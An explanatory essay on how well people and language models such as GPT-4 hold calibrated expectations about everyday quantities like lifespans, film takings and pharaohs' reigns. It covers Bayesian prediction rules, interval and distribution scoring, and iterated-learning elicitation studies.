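# Do language models hold calibrated priors about real-world quantities and durations?

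## What it means for a model's expectations about a quantity to be calibrated

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People ask chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, for numbers that nobody can know for certain, such as what a house will sell for, how long a repair will take, or how many patients a drug will help. Any answer depends on some expectation about which values are common and which are rare. Statisticians call such expectations calibrated when they agree with what actually happens, but they use the word for more than one kind of agreement.

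Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) open *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* by asking how long a 60-year-old man will live. An answer of 77 is sensible, 61 is odd and 130 is absurd. Anyone who can see that is drawing on a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible lifespan. The prior is the distribution that applies before any facts about this particular man are known. Griffiths and Tenenbaum take theirs from actuarial data, in which lifespans, leaving aside infant deaths, roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 16.

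The man's age is the evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of that evidence given each possible lifespan. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that one is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life, so the likelihood of meeting him at 60 is 1 divided by his lifespan, or zero if the lifespan is shorter than 60. They multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the result to add up to one, which gives the posterior, the distribution after the evidence. Their prediction is the posterior's median, the value with half the probability on either side, which is between 76 and 77 for the 60-year-old. The median is the 50% quantile. Similarly, the 90% quantile is the value with 90% of the probability below it, and the quantile function lists all such values from the lowest to the highest.

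Few people would do this calculation, but their guesses about many everyday quantities come close to its results. Similarly, a language model's answers can look as if they came from a table of lifespans even if the model doesn't contain one. The model's implicit prior is the probability distribution over a quantity that it seems, from its answers, to have held before seeing specific evidence.

### Shapes of distribution

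The bell curve, or Gaussian, is symmetrical, and values far from the centre are very rare. It fits lifespans reasonably well, but not the valuations of start-up companies, most of which are modest while a few are enormous. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) give these valuations as a typical case for the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

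Film takings have an even longer tail. They approximately follow a power law, where the probability density at a value x is proportional to x^(−γ) for some constant γ, so doubling x always cuts the density by the same factor. The reigns of the pharaohs fit an Erlang distribution, with density proportional to x·e^(−x/β). This density rises from zero to a peak and then decays exponentially at a rate set by the constant β.

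Each shape of prior leads to a different prediction rule. Griffiths and Tenenbaum show that under a power law the posterior median is the amount so far times 2^(1/γ). For films the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should end near $60 million and one that has taken $6 million near $9 million. Under an Erlang prior the best guess adds a constant, β times the natural logarithm of 2. The β that fits pharaohs' reigns is 9.34, so the best guess is about six and a half more years, whether the pharaoh has reigned for three years or twenty-three. Under a Gaussian the guess stays near the mean until the amount so far approaches it. Someone who applied the film rule to lifespans would expect a 10-year-old girl to die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112, and no single multiplier would correct both predictions.

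### Where a model's distribution comes from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a short string of digits. If the answer fits into one token, these probabilities form a distribution over answers. For a longer number, the probabilities of successive tokens are multiplied together. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) had a model reply with only an integer, took the probabilities of its most likely first tokens and rescaled them to add up to one. They could do this for only one of their commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, because the other companies did not provide enough of the probabilities.

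Most researchers therefore use some other form of elicitation, which means any procedure for getting a distribution from a person or a model. They may ask the same question many times and pool the replies, which gives a sampled distribution. They may also ask the model to write down probabilities, quantiles or parameters, which gives a stated distribution that often differs from the sampled one.

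Sampling also depends on a setting called temperature. Before the software draws a token at random, it raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Two answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. For a Gaussian, this operation multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of T but does not move the centre. The width of a sampled distribution therefore depends partly on the chosen temperature, and raising the temperature cannot correct a wrong centre.

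Calibration also depends on how a model was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses, has been trained further on instructions and good replies, often using human ratings. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, compared the two on problems where the text determines the right probabilities. In one problem, somebody draws a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The next word should be "red" with a probability of about 50%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, gave it 99.7%. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, put only 38% of its probability on the two colours, since the sentence could continue in many other ways, and tuning raised this to 80%. Across the models, however, tuning also concentrated the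 probabilities too heavily on a single option. Far stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are better evidence that tuning can narrow a distribution than of how much it does so now.

Even a base model that reproduced its training text perfectly would match how often numbers appear in writing, which differs from how often those values occur in the world. Lovering and colleagues point out that numbers ending in 5 are more common than numbers ending in 7 in large training collections. This does not make people more likely to die at 75 than at 77.

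### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Suppose a model has to give a probability distribution for the lifespan of a man it knows nothing else about. Even with perfect knowledge of mortality, its distribution should be wide, because men die at different ages. The model is calibrated if its distribution matches the population distribution, which describes how the quantity varies across cases in the world. The two can be compared directly by plotting one over the other.

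The average lifespan of men, by contrast, is one fixed number. A model unsure of it may also answer with a distribution, but the width now reflects the model's ignorance rather than variation in the world. Renda and colleagues test models on quantities of this type, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. We can judge whether a model's uncertainty about such statistics is calibrated only over many questions. If it is, about nine in ten of the model's 90% intervals should contain the true value.

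The right uncertainty for an average can be much smaller than the right uncertainty for a single case. If men's lifespans have a standard deviation of 16 years, the average of 10,000 randomly chosen lifespans has a standard error of 0.16 years. Using either figure for the other quantity would misstate the uncertainty by a factor of 100. A loosely worded question such as "How long do men live?" could be about the average or about one man's lifespan, and a researcher who scores the answer against the wrong one may wrongly conclude that the model is miscalibrated.

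Matching a population also doesn't guarantee useful predictions for individual cases. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe a weather forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day, ignoring current atmospheric conditions. Outcomes fall into this forecaster's quantiles with the right frequencies, as they do for an ideal forecaster who uses all the available information. Gneiting and colleagues therefore ask for forecasts that are as sharp (concentrated) as possible while remaining calibrated. A model that predicted a lifespan of "75, give or take 16" for every man would pass the calibration test, but its prediction would be useless to a 60-year-old with heart failure because it wouldn't account for his age or condition.

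Forecasts can also look calibrated because their errors cancel. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster who hands each task at random to one of three students, one biased upwards, one biased downwards and one too vague. Every forecast is wrong, yet over the long run the stated and actual frequencies never differ by more than 0.0032. A model that underestimated prices and overestimated durations could look calibrated in the same way if someone pooled the two, which is a good reason to check each kind of quantity separately.

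### Scoring intervals and distributions

The simplest check is coverage, the share of true values y that fall inside a model's stated intervals from L to U:

coverage = (number of cases with L ≤ y ≤ U) / (number of cases)

A test of calibration compares the share of real values that fall inside a model's interval with the interval's stated confidence level. For example, a hypothetical model's lifespans might follow a Gaussian with mean 80 years and standard deviation 8, while real lifespans follow one with mean 75 and standard deviation 16. The model's central 90% interval would run from 66.8 to 93.2 years and contain only 57% of real lifespans.

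Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster can reach 90% by giving an absurdly wide interval nine times and a hopeless one the tenth. The Winkler interval score closes this loophole by charging for width as well. For an interval with a stated confidence of 1 − α it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end of the interval, or 0 if y lies inside)

and lower is better. At 90% confidence α is 0.1, so every year outside the interval costs 20 points. The hypothetical model scores 26 for a man who dies at 80 and 163 for one who dies at 60. The 90% interval of the true distribution, 48.7 to 101.3, scores 53 for both men. Averaged over all real lifespans, the model scores about 109 and the true distribution about 66.

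The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges a whole distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, a paper of 2025, traces it to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976. Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives to values of x or below, and let 1(x ≥ y) be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value y. The score adds up the squared gap between them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

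The continuous ranked probability score equals the average distance between the truth and a random draw from the model's distribution, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower scores are better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe it as a generalisation of the absolute error, and the two are equal when the forecast is a single number. For the man who dies at 60, a single guess of 80 scores 20 years, the hypothetical model's distribution scores 15.5, and the true distribution scores 9.0.

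The CRPS and the Winkler score are both proper, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the distribution they actually believe, but the CRPS penalises the hypothetical model less. The model's average CRPS is 10.3, which is 14% above the true distribution's 9.0, while its Winkler score at the 90% level is 65% too high. Bracher and colleagues remark that the CRPS can seem lenient towards a forecast that missed the outcome altogether. An overconfident model will therefore look much better in a study that reports only the CRPS than in one that reports intervals. Neither score alone is enough to tell whether the forecast's centre, width or shape is wrong.

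### Splitting the error into location, spread and shape

A measure of distance between two distributions supplies that missing detail. Line up the model's lifespans and the real ones from shortest to longest, pair them off, square each gap and take the average. The result is the squared Wasserstein distance (of order two). Write m1 and s1 for the mean and standard deviation of the model's distribution, m2 and s2 for those of the real one, and r for the correlation between the two quantile functions, that is, between the paired values. The distance then splits exactly, as *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (2011) sets out:

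(m1 − m2)² + (s1 − s2)² + 2·s1·s2·(1 − r)

Each quantile function is its mean plus its standard deviation times a standardised curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The standardised curves average to zero, so the means separate from the rest of the squared difference. The remainder is s1² + s2² − 2·s1·s2·r, which equals the sum of the last two terms.

The first term measures error in the centre of the model's distribution (location error), and the second measures error in its width (spread error). Together they make up parameter error. The last term measures shape error, the mismatch that remains after shifting and stretching the model's distribution to fit as well as possible. It is zero only when r is 1, which happens when the two distributions are shifted and stretched copies of each other.

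For the hypothetical model, the location term is (80 − 75)² = 25, the spread term is (8 − 16)² = 64, and the shape term is 0 because both distributions are Gaussian. The total is 89 squared years, and its square root gives a typical gap of 9.4 years. A reader who compared only the averages would see that the model's is five years too high but miss the larger error, which is that the model assigns far too little probability to early and very late deaths.

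*The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (Sauerberg, 2026) uses all three terms to compare ages at death in real populations. For Japanese and American women in 2019, the terms were 34.07 for location, 8.54 for spread and 2.01 for shape, so the difference was mainly that Japanese women lived longer. For England and Wales compared with Iceland in 1849, they were 0.00 for location, 29.76 for spread and 34.43 for shape. Life expectancy was practically the same in the two populations, but in Iceland many more children died and fewer people died from mid-life onwards.

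The correlation r in the 1849 comparison produced the largest of the three terms, even though its value of 0.98 looks like near-perfect agreement. Quantile functions only rise, so any two of them correlate strongly. According to *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation* (2026), r is the highest correlation that two quantities with these distributions could have under any pairing. Values well below 1 point to a drastic mismatch. Suppose start-up valuations are log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, and a model describes them with a Gaussian that has the right mean and standard deviation. Then r is 0.76, and the Gaussian puts more than a fifth of its probability on valuations below zero.

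The split suits only population distributions. If the truth is one fixed number, s2 is 0 and the shape term drops out, leaving the squared error of the mean plus the model's own variance. A model could then always improve its result by reporting less uncertainty than it has. For uncertainty about a statistic, one has to return to coverage, the Winkler score and the CRPS.

The outcome also depends on the units. Suppose start-up values have a log-normal distribution with a median of $10 million both in the world and in a model's expectations, but the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1 in the world and 0.5 in the model. In logarithms, the location, spread and shape terms are 0, 0.25 and 0, so the only error is in spread. In millions of dollars, they are about 27, 243 and 19. There is now a shape error, and also a location error even though the medians agree, because the mean of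 a log-normal distribution with a fixed median increases with its spread.

Logarithms treat errors as ratios, which is often what matters for quantities that range widely. Epstein and colleagues score answers as powers of ten for this reason. The number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania is 13 on their scale, and an answer of 12 is wrong by one, a factor of ten. For power laws, logarithms may be necessary. The multiplier of 1.5 for films implies a γ of about 1.7, which is too low for a finite mean (γ must exceed 2) or a finite variance (γ must exceed 3). The split therefore does not exist in dollars for such a distribution, and the dollar figures from any finite list of films will depend mostly on which blockbusters it includes.

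## How well people predict lifespans, film earnings and reigns

People's predictions of a film's earnings give clues to the distribution of earnings they expect, which can't be observed directly. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave people a partial figure, such as a film's earnings so far, and asked them to predict the final total. They compared the answers with the best possible predictions from real data. Researchers have since asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions, so the human answers also serve as a benchmark.

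### The questions and the data

One group of 208 undergraduates predicted film takings, the lengths of poems, men's lifespans and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. Another group of 142 predicted the running times of films, the lengths of careers in the US House of Representatives, the baking times of cakes and the time callers spend on hold to a telephone box office. Both groups also predicted the lengths of marriages. The instructions were to answer from intuition and not to make complicated calculations. In the poem question, for example, a friend reads out her favourite line and mentions that it is line 5, and the student guesses the poem's length.

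Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed each student one value for each quantity, picked at random from a set of five. The films had earned $1, $6, $10, $40 or $100 million so far, and the men were 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96 years old. The researchers threw out answers that were not numbers or were impossibly low, which left between 126 and 197 answers for each quantity other than marriages. The median at each value is therefore based on about 25 to 40 students' answers.

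They got the true distributions from public websites in 2003, where they collected the earnings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems, the running times of 233 hit films, the careers of 2,150 House members, 619 cake recipes and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. They took lifespans from a complete life table.

### Deriving the prediction rules

Let t be the amount so far and p(x) the prior probability density of a total of x. With all moments equally likely, the posterior is proportional to p(x)/x above t and zero below it. The probability that the total exceeds some value m is

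P(total > m) = (∫ p(x)/x dx from m to ∞) / (∫ p(x)/x dx from t to ∞)

and the prediction is the m that makes this one half.

Under a power law, p(x)/x is proportional to x^(−γ−1), so its integral from m upwards is proportional to m^(−γ)/γ. Dividing this by the same integral from t upwards cancels the constants and gives (t/m)^γ, which equals one half when m = 2^(1/γ) × t.

The Erlang prior is proportional to x·e^(−x/β), and dividing it by x leaves e^(−x/β). The integral of this from m upwards is β·e^(−m/β). Dividing that by the integral from t upwards gives e^(−(m−t)/β), which equals one half when m = t + β ln 2.

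The Gaussian has no such formula, so one has to find the median numerically. With a mean lifespan of 75, the predictions for men aged 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96 are about 71, 72, 77, 91 and 101. The predictions for the youngest men are a little below 75 because a single year is a larger share of a short life, so meeting a man at 18 is slight evidence that his life will be short.

On a graph of predictions against t, a power-law prior gives a straight line through zero, an Erlang prior gives a line with a slope of 1 that starts above zero, and a Gaussian prior gives a curve. We can therefore infer the shape of someone's prior from the form of their prediction rule, and the prior's parameters from the constants in that rule.

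Identifying the kind of prior behind someone's predictions takes at least two examples. Someone who expects a film that has earned $40 million so far to finish at $60 million may be multiplying by 1.5 or adding $20 million. If the same person expects a film that has earned $6 million to finish at $9 million, they are multiplying, which matches a power-law prior with a γ of ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.71. If they expect it to finish at $26 million, they are adding, which matches an Erlang prior with a β of 20 / ln 2, or about 29.

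Griffiths and Tenenbaum also considered a simpler theory, in which people use the same vague prior for everything, with a density proportional to 1/x. Under this prior, a power law with γ = 1, the prediction is always twice the amount so far. The students' answers were very different from these predictions, which would have a 61-year-old living to 122.

### Where the students were right

Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe the students' predictions as indistinguishable from the best possible ones for lifespans, film running times, film earnings, poem lengths and the length of careers in the House. The students' predicted lifespans stayed flat for younger ages and then rose with age, while their predicted film earnings were proportional to the earnings so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the best predictions entirely from real data and the assumption that people encounter each case at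 a random moment, without fitting them to the students' answers.

Cake baking times were a harder test because recipes cluster around certain times, which makes the distribution too irregular for any of the three standard shapes. The students' predictions were still close to the best possible, so their expectations don't seem to be limited to simple curves.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not test accuracy for the other two quantities, time on hold and the length of marriages. Specialists disagreed over whether long waits on hold are exponentially rare or follow a power law, so there was no agreed true distribution to compare with the answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum instead worked backwards from the answers to infer what people expect, and found that a power law with γ = 2.43 fitted best. Under that distribution, the predicted total wait is 1.33 times the time already waited, so someone who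 has waited 3 minutes expects 4 in total and someone who has waited 23 expects about 31. For marriages, 52% of the students answered "forever", which left no median number to analyse. That percentage is close to the share of marriages that do not end in divorce.

### The pharaohs

The students' predictions for pharaohs had the form that an Erlang prior requires, but they were too high. To find out why, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned. Their median answer was 30 years, whereas the historical records give a typical reign of less than 16. The median of an Erlang distribution of this kind is about 1.68 times β, so the students' answer implies a β of 17.9, compared with 9.34 from the records.

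For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the rule gives a total reign of 11 + 17.9 × 0.693 = 23.4 years with the students' β and 17.5 years with the true β. The gap is about six years however long the pharaoh has ruled, because the rule adds a constant that depends only on β. Predictions made with the students' β closely matched the answers in the main experiment.

This error is in the parameter β and leaves the distribution's shape correct. The mean is 2β and the standard deviation is β√2, so overestimating β makes the average reign too long and the variation between reigns too large. The squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions splits into about 293 for location, 147 for spread and 0 for shape. The zero depends on the students' prior being an Erlang distribution, and the only evidence for that is the pattern of five medians.

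Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy. They may have known roughly how long modern monarchs reign and shortened the figure for ancient Egypt, but not by enough. Kings and pharaohs leave office for similar reasons, such as death, so even someone who knew little about Egypt would get the shape of the distribution right by this analogy. The experiment did not test this explanation.

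### Does each person know the distribution, or only the crowd?

Each student made only one prediction per quantity, so the close match was between the real data and the group's median predictions. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued that the individuals might know very little. In *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009), Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish describe and test MinK, the rival model that Mozer and his colleagues proposed.

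The MinK model assumes that each person remembers only a few examples, usually two. To predict the lifespan of a 50-year-old, they discard any remembered lifespan below 50 and answer with the smallest one left. Someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 says 70. If no examples are left, as when the remembered deaths were at 14 and 36, the person adds a fixed percentage to 50. Each person's answers are crude, but different people remember different examples, and those examples come from the real distribution. Pooled over many simulated people, the answers matched the 2006 results even more closely than the Bayesian model did.

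To separate the two accounts, Lewandowsky and colleagues used iterated learning, which uses each answer to generate the next question. If someone predicts that a man will live to 80, the next question on lifespans is about a man whose age is a random number up to 80. The new prediction sets the upper limit for the next age, and so on.

Such a chain can reveal a person's prior. Suppose a total is drawn from the prior, and the experimenter picks a random point t below it. If the person replies with a random draw from the posterior given t, the reply also follows the prior, because the posterior is the distribution of totals that could have led to t. Once the answers follow the prior, they keep following it, and Griffiths and Kalish had proved in 2007 that under mild conditions they converge to it from any starting point. The result depends on people giving random draws. If someone always gave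 the median, each film prediction would be 1.5 times a random fraction of the last one, and the predictions would shrink over successive rounds.

Under MinK, by contrast, a question eventually falls below the smallest remembered example, and from then on the person gives that example as the answer every time. In simulations with two examples, 94% to 100% of chains had become constant after ten rounds for every quantity except films, where 77% had.

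The experiment had 35 participants at universities in Australia and Louisiana. Each answered 20 linked questions on each of eight quantities, with all 160 questions mixed in random order. The effect of the starting value disappeared within one to four rounds. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the last ten answers in each chain with both models, leaving out marriages and waiting times. The errors below are the typical gaps between the quantiles of people's answers and those that each model predicts. The slope is how much a person's answer rose when t rose by one.

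| Quantity | Error of Bayesian model | Error of MinK, two examples | Average slope | People with a slope of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings ($ million) | 34.6 | 125.2 | 0.86 | 1 of 35 |
| Poems (lines) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 3 of 35 |
| Lifespans (years) | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 9 of 35 |
| Pharaohs' reigns (years) | 3.3 | 16.9 | 0.82 | 3 of 35 |
| Running times (minutes) | 10.7 | 18.6 | 0.13 | 16 of 35 |
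| Cakes (minutes) | 7.0 | 10.9 | 0.22 | 5 of 35 |

MinK did slightly better on poems and lifespans and much worse on films and pharaohs. The slopes are stronger evidence against it, because it predicts a slope of zero for nearly everyone. Lifespans and running times are weak evidence here because a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior would also give almost the same answer to most questions. But for the other four quantities, at most five of the 35 people had a slope of zero or less. Fatigue doesn't easily explain the pattern either, because the same people settled on very different distributions for different quantities in the same session.

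MinK also has the odd consequence that a person with perfect knowledge of lifespans would predict that every 60-year-old is about to die. This is because the more examples someone remembers, the closer the smallest one above t will be to t.

Individual people's priors can be inaccurate even if MinK is wrong. The quantiles of people's film answers had a squared correlation of 0.99 with the Bayesian model's but typically differed from them by $35 million, which is possible because errors of location and spread don't lower a correlation. The film slope of 0.86 is also well below the power-law rule's 1.5, although ten answers per person give only a rough estimate. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared people's answers directly with the real distributions and found the wrong spread for film earnings and pharaohs' reigns, and hints of the wrong shape for film running times and cake baking times.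 The medians for those last two had looked good in 2006, so matching a few medians is an easier test than matching a whole distribution.

The experiment's chains rule out the theory that people rely on a small, fixed set of remembered examples, but they don't rule out every theory based on remembered examples. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that people might have a large store of examples and retrieve a few new ones for each question. If people favoured examples in proportion to 1/x among those above t, their answers would be indistinguishable from draws from the posterior. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, likewise argue that memory for examples can approximate Bayesian inference without anyone multiplying probabilities.

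### Were the predictions really the best possible?

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, dispute the claim that the students' predictions were optimal. Among other objections, they suspect that researchers report the tasks that suit their theory more often than the ones that don't. People extrapolate well in the 2006 experiment, but in other experiments an irrelevant number can pull their estimates towards it. The 2006 paper did report that the students predicted pharaohs' reigns poorly, but most of its questions were about familiar things, and good predictions about those are weak evidence that people predict unfamiliar things well.

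Their other complaint is that the match depends on the choice of model, and they reanalyse the poems to show this. Griffiths and Tenenbaum plotted the predicted total length, but the question already gives part of that total. If a student hears line 12 and predicts 20 lines when the best answer is 16, the totals look close, but the student has predicted eight more lines instead of four.

The model also assumes that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis checked this against a collection of favourite passages from the Academy of American Poets and found that people mostly choose the beginning or the end. In the supplement to their paper, they work out how many more lines one should expect if one takes this into account:

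| Line quoted | 2 | 5 | 12 | 32 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average prediction of lines left | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Best prediction if all lines are equally likely | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Best prediction from real favourite passages | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The students' predictions were on average 3.6 lines away from the original model's and 8.6 away from the revised model's. The original model describes the students better, but if the revised model describes poetry better, their predictions were far from optimal. The revised figures are rough because the collection is small and noisy, and most of its passages run to several lines.

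Marcus and Davis raise a similar objection to the film question. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody ever heard a running total of $10 million for it. At any given moment, most films in cinemas have already earned most of their eventual total, so the right multiplier would be lower than 1.5 and the students' predictions were too high.

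Marcus and Davis describe these as problems with the prior, but where a favourite line falls in a poem and when a film earns its money belong to the likelihood. A student could know exactly how film takings are distributed and still predict badly by wrongly assuming that all moments are equally likely. The objections therefore weaken the claim that people predict optimally more than the claim that they know the distributions. They also make people's priors harder to infer, since an error in the assumed likelihood can hide an error in the prior or make a correct prior look wrong. Lewandowsky and colleagues concede a related point, that a person's prior can't be observed separately from how the person turns a posterior into an answer. The pharaoh result is better supported than the others because Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked directly about a typical reign.

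Griffiths, Chater and colleagues had already argued, in reply to an earlier critique, that behaviour can be optimal only relative to a stated problem and stated assumptions. They agreed that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints on those assumptions, and defended the 2006 paper because it took its priors from real data. That defence does not apply to the likelihood, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed for simplicity.

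Griffiths and Tenenbaum also co-wrote a formal reply to Marcus and Davis, *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015). In *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*, their co-author Frank (2014) defends a different model, of how listeners interpret words, but his point applies here too. If researchers settle on a model in advance and it fits, the remaining complaint is that they should try it on more tasks. The 2009 chains of questions did this for the everyday predictions, although they kept the assumption of random moments and so could not test it. In their rejoinder, *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis maintain that Bayesian theory offers no principled way to choose among the many possible models, and that even the rule for turning a posterior into an answer varies from paper to paper. For everyday quantities, the 2006 analysis uses the posterior median and the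 2009 analysis uses a random draw from the posterior. The two rules give similar results when many people each answer once, because the median of their draws is close to the posterior median, but different results when one person answers repeatedly.

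## GPT-4's expectations about everyday quantities

A chain of questions, each based on the previous answer, can reveal a person's prior if the person answers with random draws from the posterior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this method on OpenAI's GPT-4, using the six everyday quantities from the 2009 experiment. "In-context" means that the model responds to the text of each question without being retrained.

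### One chain, step by step

The lifespan chain starts with a random age, such as 20. A program asks GPT-4 for a single estimate of the age a random 20-year-old man might reach. If GPT-4 replies 65, the program picks a random age between 1 and 65, such as 51, and asks the same question about a 51-year-old. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 questions for each quantity and treated the 100 final answers as a sample from GPT-4's implicit prior. They set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

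The pharaoh question illustrates why this can work. Under the Erlang prior, a random draw from the posterior equals the number of years so far plus an exponentially distributed extra with mean β. If the answers in one round follow the prior, their mean is 2β. The next question sets the years so far to a random fraction of the last answer, which averages β, and the extra adds another β, so the new mean is again 2β. The variance also stays at the prior's 2β², because the years so far and the extra each contribute β².

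The starting point soon stops mattering. If the mean answer is 80 years too high in one round, it is 40 years too high in the next and about 0.02 years too high twelve rounds later. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

### What the chains produced

Zhu and Griffiths used a statistical test to judge when the answers had stopped changing from round to round.

| Quantity | Upper limit for the starting value | Rounds until the answers settled |
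|---|---|---|
| Men's lifespans | 150 years | 2 |
| Cake baking times | 120 minutes | 3 |
| Film running times | 800 minutes | 5 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 100 years | 8 |
| Poem lengths | 200 lines | 10 |
| Film takings | $3,000 million | 11 |

GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for all six quantities. The rest of the distribution sometimes differed, most of all for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people greatly overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more realistically. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 and add that its distributions are often less variable than people's.

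Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye, because the human distributions were available only as published graphs. They report no means or standard deviations for the six quantities, and they didn't test GPT-4's answers against real lifespans or film takings. Agreement with people is a poor substitute for that test, since the 2009 experiment found that people's own distributions had the wrong spread for films and pharaohs. Agreement on the most common value is also weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. A power law peaks at its smallest value, so two people could agree on the peak and still disagree completely about the highest-earning films.

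The same paper includes a stricter check, on questions about how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off. The check used the prior from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For proteins that turn genes on, the typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 for a flat prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that turn genes off, the chains' prior did slightly worse than the flat one, at 0.27 against 0.26. The paper does not apply this check to the everyday quantities, where it would have been useful. A prior for lifespans, for example, implies a particular answer for a 61-year-old, which could be compared with the answer GPT-4 gives when asked directly.

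### Superhuman AI, zero emissions and a Mars colony

Zhu and Griffiths then used chains to ask GPT-4 about three events for which there are no data. When they asked directly, it mostly returned apologies and wide ranges of dates. For the chains, they split each event into two stages. In the first chain, they asked when AI might surpass humans in all areas if it reaches human-level intelligence by year T. The program drew each new T at random from the years between 2024 and the previous answer. The other two chains went from fully renewable energy to zero carbon emissions, and from a colony on the Moon to one on Mars. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. For comparison, Zhu and Griffiths cite a 2023 survey in which experts put the chance of superhuman AI by 2047 at 50%.

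These medians may tell us very little about when GPT-4 expects anything to happen. Suppose a model has no expectations about dates and always answers that the second stage will come k years after the first. Its chain still converges to a distribution, with a median of 2024 + 1.89k. Fixed delays of about 9.5, 11 and 14 years would therefore produce medians of 2042, 2045 and 2050. The 2024 in the formula is there only because the researchers chose it as the earliest possible date for the first stage. Ruling out this explanation would require checking how GPT-4's answers vary with T, which the medians do not show.

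### How a correct prior can come out wrong

Zhu and Griffiths state their key assumption that GPT-4 answers with draws from a posterior. GPT-4 might instead report one typical value, such as the posterior median, which would be a sensible response to a request for a single number. There is also evidence that tuned models often fail to draw proper samples.

Suppose a model knows the distribution of pharaohs' reigns perfectly, with β = 9.34, and always answers with the posterior median. Each answer is then a random fraction of the previous answer plus β ln 2, or 6.47 years. The mean m of the settled chain must satisfy m = m/2 + 6.47, so it is 12.9 years. The variance V must satisfy

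V = (V + m²)/3 − m²/4

which gives V = m²/8 and a standard deviation of 4.6 years. The table compares this with other ways of answering from the same correct prior.

| The model's answer | Mean of the settled chain (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw from the posterior | 18.7 | 13.2 |
| The posterior mean | 18.7 | 6.6 |
| The posterior median | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| The single most probable total | 0 | 0 |

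Only the first row recovers the prior. In the last row, the most probable total is always the number of years the pharaoh has already reigned, so each answer is a random fraction of the previous one and the chain shrinks toward zero.

Taken at face value, the median chain would suggest that the model expects reigns to be about six years too short and far too similar. The distribution of its answers also has the wrong shape. None are below 6.47 years, compared with 15% under the prior, and only about 0.3% are above 30 years, compared with 17%.

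An error in the method can also hide an error in the prior. The students in the 2006 experiment expected pharaohs' reigns to average 35.8 years (β = 17.9). A model that held the same mistaken belief but always answered with the median would produce a chain with a mean of 24.8, much closer to the true 18.7. GPT-4's realistic estimates for pharaohs may therefore reflect better knowledge of Egypt, or the same mistaken belief combined with less random answers.

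For lifespans, the error is almost entirely in the spread. With the Gaussian prior from the 2006 study (mean 75, standard deviation 16), a chain of posterior medians settles at a mean of about 74 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, less than a quarter of the prior's. Zhu and Griffiths found something similar in GPT-4, whose distributions peaked where people's did but were often narrower. The chains can't show whether GPT-4's prior is too narrow or its answers leave out variation that the prior contains.

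Films are the worst case because, under the power law, a chain of median answers typically shrinks by 45% a round and drifts towards zero. Chains that began with random values up to $3,000 million would have a median of $6.0 million after 11 rounds and $3.3 million after 12. A test comparing those two rounds in 100 chains would usually miss the fall, because the chains would differ by factors of about 30. In the real experiment, the film chains were also the slowest to settle, taking 11 of the 12 rounds, so their final answers are the least reliable.

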